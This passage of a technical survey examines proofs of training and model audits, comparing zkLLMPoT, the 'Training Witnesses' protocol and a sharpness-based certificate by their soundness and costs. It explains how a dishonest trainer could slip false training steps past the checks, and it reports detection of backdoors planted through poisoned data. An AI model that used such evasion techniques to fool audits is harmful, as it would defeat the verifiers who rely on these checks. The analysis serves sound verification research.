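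Learning theorists had already studied guarantees about a population. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines PAC verification, in which a verifier with access to labelled samples must accept good hypotheses from an untrusted prover and reject bad ones. The certification study does not cite this work.

A general protocol in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) relies on a representative sample instead of an early commitment. The prover claims that a particular hypothesis is nearly the best one for the sample, and a GKR proof checks the claim. The verifier can err if the proof fails or if the sample is unrepresentative, much as the knowledge error above combines $\kappa$ and $p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$. But the prover sends the hypothesis openly, whereas certification must hide the model.

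The commitment protects the auditor only if the records are new to the provider. If the auditor draws them at random from a public benchmark, the result holds for that benchmark, but the provider may have fitted its model to all of it. A beacon could select the records, but the pool it draws from must be secret.

The provider also sees the records during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. The study lists three ways to handle this: gathering fresh data for each audit, hiding the records from the provider with secure multi-party computation, or auditing customers' queries continuously after deployment. The guarantee also depends on the data's distribution. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) defines PAC verification in terms of both the distributions for which an honest prover must succeed and those for which the verifier is protected. An insurer's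 certificate covers only the population from which the auditor sampled, and may offer little assurance about customers in a new market.

### What a proof of training still adds

A bare proof of training has no audit set in its predicate, so it gives no assurance of accuracy or fairness on fresh data. A verifier who wants that assurance can ask for a commit-sample-prove audit of the same model commitment. The audit's guarantee holds even if the provider tried thousands of seeds or edited the weights by hand, because the sample is independent of everything done before the commitment. A verifier who only needs assurance of average accuracy therefore does not need the proof of training.

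If the seed comes from a beacon, the two protocols need separate random draws. The trainer needs its seed before training, while the auditor must select the audit records after the trainer has committed to the finished model. If one public value determined both, the trainer would know the audit records before training and could prepare for them.

However, an audit of averages can miss targeted harm. In the insurer's example, a model that wrongly refuses every claim from a group making up 4 percent of customers could pass if it made few other errors. So could a model chosen for its decision about one person. Unlike the audit, controlling the seed limits the second abuse, though a trainer who can alter the data before committing can still target someone that way.

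Some properties, such as differential privacy, concern the training process and can't be determined from a sample of predictions, so the study's template does not extend to them. Experimental privacy tests often take a lot of computation, and both these tests and private training rely on assumptions about the training data that an auditor can't easily check. A proof such as Confidential-DPproof remains useful, but only if someone other than the provider vouches for the data. The study suggests that each person sign their record with their own key, and that the provider prove that every training record carries a valid signature from one individual. It leaves to future work an efficient version and a proof that this would stop more general attacks.

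## What is claimed when the full run is not proved: proposals of 2026

At Kaizen's reported speed, proving the full training of a modest image classifier would take years, and language models are a hundred or more times larger. Three proposals from 2026 therefore prove something smaller than "this model is the output of this run". *zkLLMPoT* proves how well a committed language model does on text that the auditor picks. The directional sharpness certificate of Tan and colleagues proves a score calculated from a finished model and its training data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep the claim about the run but check only a sample of its steps. (This Sharma is not the author of the thesis on data provenance discussed earlier.)

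| | zkLLMPoT | Training Witnesses | Directional sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | the weights attain a stated value on given text | every step follows one update rule, and the run contains the released model | the model's score on the data is below a threshold |
| Committed | weights and intermediate values | batches, update rule, and short digests of the weights and optimiser state | training data |
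| Randomness | the auditor picks the text | a program on the trainer's machine picks the checks, and the trainer supplies the training seeds | a public seed from an unspecified source |
| Left open | how the trainer got the weights, and from what data | what the initial weights contain, and why the trainer chose this data and seed | whether the model came from this data, and where the data came from |

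### A value that the weights attain

In zkLLMPoT, the statement contains the architecture $\mathcal{A}$, an objective $\mathcal{L}$ such as the loss in predicting the next token, the test sequences $S$, a commitment to the weights $\theta$, and a value $v$. The witness contains the weights and the intermediate values of the calculation. The relation is

$$v = \mathcal{L}(f_{\mathcal{A},\theta}(S)),$$

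where $f_{\mathcal{A},\theta}$ is the model. The auditor first fixes the objective and a range of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the sequences, the order that the certification study recommends for fresh audit data.

In the running example, suppose the auditor tests the weight 0.52 on the point A = (1, 2). The trainer proves that the loss is half of $(0.52 - 2)^2$, or 1.10. The relation contains no dataset, initial weight or update, so a trainer who bought the weight, stole it or typed it in can produce the same proof. The paper warns against reading a certificate as a guarantee of provenance, although the system's name ends in "proof of training". The system resembles the second stage of ZkAudit without the first.

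The proof does support an inference about training, because a low loss on new text suggests that somebody trained the model well for text of that kind. But the theorem covers only the sequences in $S$, and the benchmarks use a single sequence of 512 tokens. The insurer's audit in the previous section needed 9,502 records. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of sequences, a proof for 9,502 sequences would take almost six days for a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

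The auditor can replace the objective without changing the rest of the proof. It might ask for the difference in loss between two groups, or for the loss on a particular passage, where a very low value suggests that the model memorised it. Even the loss on a passage does not show whether the trainer used that passage, because a stock phrase has a low loss in a model that never saw it, and a model that saw a passage once may not have memorised it.

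To compare two checkpoints, the trainer adds a reference checkpoint to the witness. The paper mentions this option but does not specify a protocol. In the protocol its components suggest, the trainer commits to both checkpoints, the auditor picks the sequences, and the trainer proves both losses and their difference, which takes about twice the work. For the weights 0.2 and 0.52, the loss on A falls from 1.62 to 1.10.

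The auditor has to control the reference, because a trainer who can choose it freely could commit to the weight −1 and show a fall from 4.50 to 1.10. A public model or a commitment from an earlier date would prevent this. Even then, the comparison shows only that one checkpoint does better than the other on the text tested. It does not show that training turned the first into the second, or that the second does better on other text. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, adapting a model to specialist text lowered its loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on the original kind from 1.19 to 1.63.

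The paper calls its system an argument of knowledge but proves only ordinary soundness, which is a familiar gap. The proof needs an extractor because the system's commitments are perfectly hiding. The components normally allow extraction, so the gap looks repairable.

The reported costs are for one sequence on an A100 graphics processor:

| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving | Proof size |
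|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.1 billion parameters | 138 s | 53.2 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 175 s | 58.8 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41.0 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42.4 s | 19.9 MiB |

Verification took less than half a second. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving would take 131 seconds. The commitment, which the trainer makes once and reuses, would take about half an hour. These figures are sums of separate measurements of each type of operation on synthetic numbers, and some are interpolated. The paper reports no timing of a complete proof for a real model.

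The zkLLMPoT paper contrasts its times of 41 to 59 seconds with Kaizen's 15 minutes per iteration on a much smaller network. These times measure different tasks, since Kaizen proves a training step and zkLLMPoT proves one use of a finished model. zkLLMPoT's proof also concerns a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so a customer who receives the original weights needs assurance that the copy was made from them.

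### A run with occasional checks

Liu and Sharma describe training as a sequence of weights $\theta_i$, optimiser states $s_i$ and batches $d_i$, linked by an update rule $f$. The number of false steps in a record $\tau$ of the run is

$$I_f(\tau) = \#\{\, i : (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) \neq f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) \,\}.$$

The trainer claims that this number is zero and that the released model appears in the record.

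A program on the trainer's machine writes the record during training. For each step, it stores a hash of the batch and short digests of the weights and the optimiser state before and after the step. A hash of this entry determines whether the program replays the step, which happens with probability $p_{\mathrm{check}}$ (1 percent in the experiments). The trainer therefore cannot first learn which steps the program will skip and then cheat only on those. In a replay, the program recalculates the step and compares the digest of the weights, the complete optimiser state and one weight picked at random.

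In proof of learning, the verifier replays steps later, on a different machine. *OVIG* (2026) notes that bit-for-bit replay is difficult in optimised training environments. Liu and Sharma largely avoid this problem by replaying a step on the same hardware while its inputs are still available. *SciCheck* (2026) stays closer to proof of learning: a scientist commits to each epoch's checkpoints and keeps only the stretches selected for checking.

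With this method, training a language model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory, whereas the proof of Garg and colleagues took thousands of times as long as training.

### The chance of missing false steps

If every replay of a false step exposes it, $k$ false steps all escape with probability

$$(1 - p_{\mathrm{check}})^k.$$

If each step has a 1 percent chance of being checked, the probability that cheating goes undetected is 99 percent for one false step, 37 percent for 100, 5 percent for 300 and 0.004 percent for 1,000. The method therefore works well against a trainer who mixes undeclared data into hundreds of steps, but badly against one who needs only one false step, such as the thief who splices in stolen weights. Jia and colleagues checked the largest updates to catch that step, whereas here every step is equally likely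 to be checked.

The bound that Liu and Sharma prove is much weaker than this formula. Their digest multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed narrow matrix with $l$ columns and hashes the result. Some changes to the weights leave the product as it was. Such a change must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in a row of the matrix, but the digest misses it, and only the comparison of one random weight can reveal it. If $g$ is the smallest value of $l + 1$ for any matrix and $|\Theta|$ is the number of weights in the model, the theorem gives

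$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid I_f(\tau) \ge k] \le \left(1 - p_{\mathrm{check}} \cdot \frac{g}{|\Theta|}\right)^k,$$

apart from negligible terms. Suppose a model has 100 million weights and $g$ is 101. The chance of exposing a false step is then guaranteed to be only about one in 100 million, and after 1,000 false steps the bound on the probability of escape is still 99.999 percent.

This worst case arises only if the trainer alters very few weights and hides the change from the digest. A false step that alters every weight fails any replay, so the simple formula applies to it. In the experiments, detection rates for corrupted training data closely matched the theoretical estimates. Liu and Sharma also tried to optimise a finished model against the digest, which an attacker can see, and found no way to change the model's behaviour much without detection. These results make it plausible that the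 simple formula holds for ordinary cheating, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does.

A trainer could also repeat a dishonest run until the checks miss every false step. To prevent this, the verifier must allow only one attempt per nonce (a random number used once) and count an abandoned run as a failure. Repetition can take far fewer runs than the 100 or so that Liu and Sharma give as their reason for calling it impractical. Their figure is the average number of steps between checks. With one false step, the trainer normally succeeds on the first run, and with 300 it needs about 20 runs.

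### A limit on the length of the update rule

The definition also requires that

$$K(f) \le B,$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the update rule, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Without such a limit, the rule could contain the result. In the running example, a trainer could declare the rule "output 0.2 after the first step and 0.70 after the second". Every recorded step would follow the rule, so $I_f(\tau)$ would be zero, and the declared points A and B would have had no influence on the model.

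For a large network, a rule of this kind would have to contain billions of weights, or the undeclared data needed to calculate them. The limit is meant to exclude such rules, so that what the model learns comes from the recorded batches. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Liu and Sharma measure the size of the compiled update program instead. Any program whose measured size is within the limit also has a Kolmogorov complexity within it, because the shortest equivalent program cannot be longer than the one measured.

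A limit on length still allows short rules with bad effects. An instruction to reverse one customer's label takes a few bytes, and a limit of 10 megabytes would leave room for 20,000 exam questions of 500 characters each. The trainer may also keep the rule secret and publish only its hash. The verifier then knows that the trainer used one rule of limited size throughout, but not whether it was the algorithm the trainer advertised.

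The initial weights can also carry hidden information. The verifier receives them, and Liu and Sharma assume that it would notice by inspection if they contained a large amount of undeclared information. This assumption is reasonable for random initial weights, which the verifier could recompute from a seed, but doubtful for fine-tuning, because nobody can look at a billion weights and tell what data produced them.

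A verifier checks whether the trainer used a particular text by looking up the hashes of its short overlapping passages in the record. This can show that a passage is present or absent, but it misses paraphrases because their hashes differ. Anyone with a copy of the record can also test guesses about the data, so the method is not zero-knowledge in the sense used for the other proofs.

All of this depends on the program that writes the record, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. The security proof assumes a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but for speed the implementation relies instead on obfuscated code that the trainer is supposed to be unable to imitate or alter. An AI coding agent failed to forge a record in eight hours, but Liu and Sharma commissioned no professional audit and do not claim that the code is fully secure.

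### A score in place of a history

The directional sharpness certificate requires no assumption about how the trainer produced the model. It concerns generalisation, meaning how small the gap is between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. This gap cannot be measured because it depends on unseen data, so Tan and colleagues certify a score that tends to rise with the gap.

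To calculate the score, the prover takes the finished weights $w_0$ and trains them for $T$ further steps. At step $t$ it draws a small batch $\xi_t$ and records the steepness of the loss, $s_t = \rho\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\xi_t}(w_t)\|$, where $\rho$ is a fixed small distance. It then updates the weights with SAM, an optimiser that steers towards regions where the loss is flat. The score is the standard deviation

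$$\gamma(w_0, D, r) = \mathrm{Std}_t\left[\log\left(\frac{s_t^2}{\mathcal{L}_{\xi_t}(w_t)} + \varepsilon\right)\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant and the public seed $r$ determines the batches. The experiments used a version of $s_t$ that also takes the size of each weight into account. The certificate proves that $\gamma(w_0, D, r) \le \tau$ for a public threshold $\tau$. The verifier has the model, while the data stay hidden behind a commitment. With a proof system that has knowledge soundness, the prover must know a dataset that gives this score.

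The score doesn't always depend on the quality of the model. In the running example with batches of one point $(x, y)$, the squared gradient is $(wx - y)^2 x^2$ and the loss is $(wx - y)^2/2$, so the ratio is $2\rho^2x^2$, whatever the weight. The weights 0.52 and 0.70 therefore get the same score on a batch with A followed by a batch with B. Any link between score and quality has to come from the behaviour of larger models.

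Tan and colleagues offer a partial theory that applies near a minimum where the loss is zero. They assume that the loss has bounded curvature, that its gradient shrinks only if the loss does, and that the loss limits the differences between batches. A minimum counts as stable if, when SAM starts nearby, the expected loss never exceeds a constant multiple of its starting value. They prove that the expected value of $s_t^2$ stays bounded at a stable minimum, and that a minimum is unstable if this value keeps growing exponentially.

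Five or ten steps cannot show that growth continues forever. The theorem is also about the size of $s_t^2$, while the score measures fluctuations in the ratio of $s_t^2$ to the loss. Under the same assumptions, the expected ratio of $s_t^2$ to the full training loss lies between the same two constants at both stable and unstable minima. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect this score to distinguish them.

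A second theorem gives the reason for using small batches. Tan and colleagues assume that in a model with a hidden flaw, the gradients of individual records are large but cancel in the average. The loss then looks flat when computed on the full dataset, while small batches reveal the individual gradients. The running example has this pattern at weight 1.2, where the gradient is −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B. But 1.2 is also the weight that fits the two points best. Gradients cancel at any minimum that does not fit every record perfectly, so cancellation alone does not indicate a flaw.

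### The evidence for the score

The case for the certificate therefore rests on experiments. Across the 1,152 image classifiers mentioned earlier, a version with five steps of 16 images had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.64 for the best of the older sharpness measures tested. Tan and colleagues also compared sound models with flawed ones that looked equally accurate to the verifier:

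| Flaw | Score of flawed model relative to sound one | Same comparison with an older measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent wrong labels | 5.6 times | 1.01 times |
| Reliance on a coloured square that gave away the label | 12 times | 1.04 times |
| Backdoor planted with 1 percent of the images | 16 times | 1.7 times |
| Large loss of accuracy after compression | 4.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 percent wrong labels, hidden by a small test set | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |

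Further tests with small language models and weaker label noise gave similar results. In one, the attacker used SAM-like steps to design the poisoned images, which makes the result more convincing. But no test included a trainer who optimised the model to get a low score, as a dishonest prover would.

The verifier must also choose the threshold. Tan and colleagues suggest calibrating it on models of known quality for the same kind of task. In their results, a classifier trained with SAM scored 1.1 and one trained with ordinary gradient descent scored 5.7, although the second had no planted flaw and its generalisation gap was only moderately larger (0.27 compared with 0.21). A verifier that set the threshold at 3 would therefore reject a model trained by the most common method.

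The 89-minute proof estimate, extrapolated from Kaizen, is for five steps of eight images. The experiments used ten steps of 16 images by default, and proving those would take almost five hours by the same formula.

Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the dataset, so the prover cannot invent or alter it. They exclude forged datasets from their threat model, so they do not consider the attack in the certification study. Authentication would show where the committed records came from, but not that the trainer used them. The prover can calculate the score for any model and any dataset, so a model trained partly on stolen records could receive a certificate that lists only the authenticated records.
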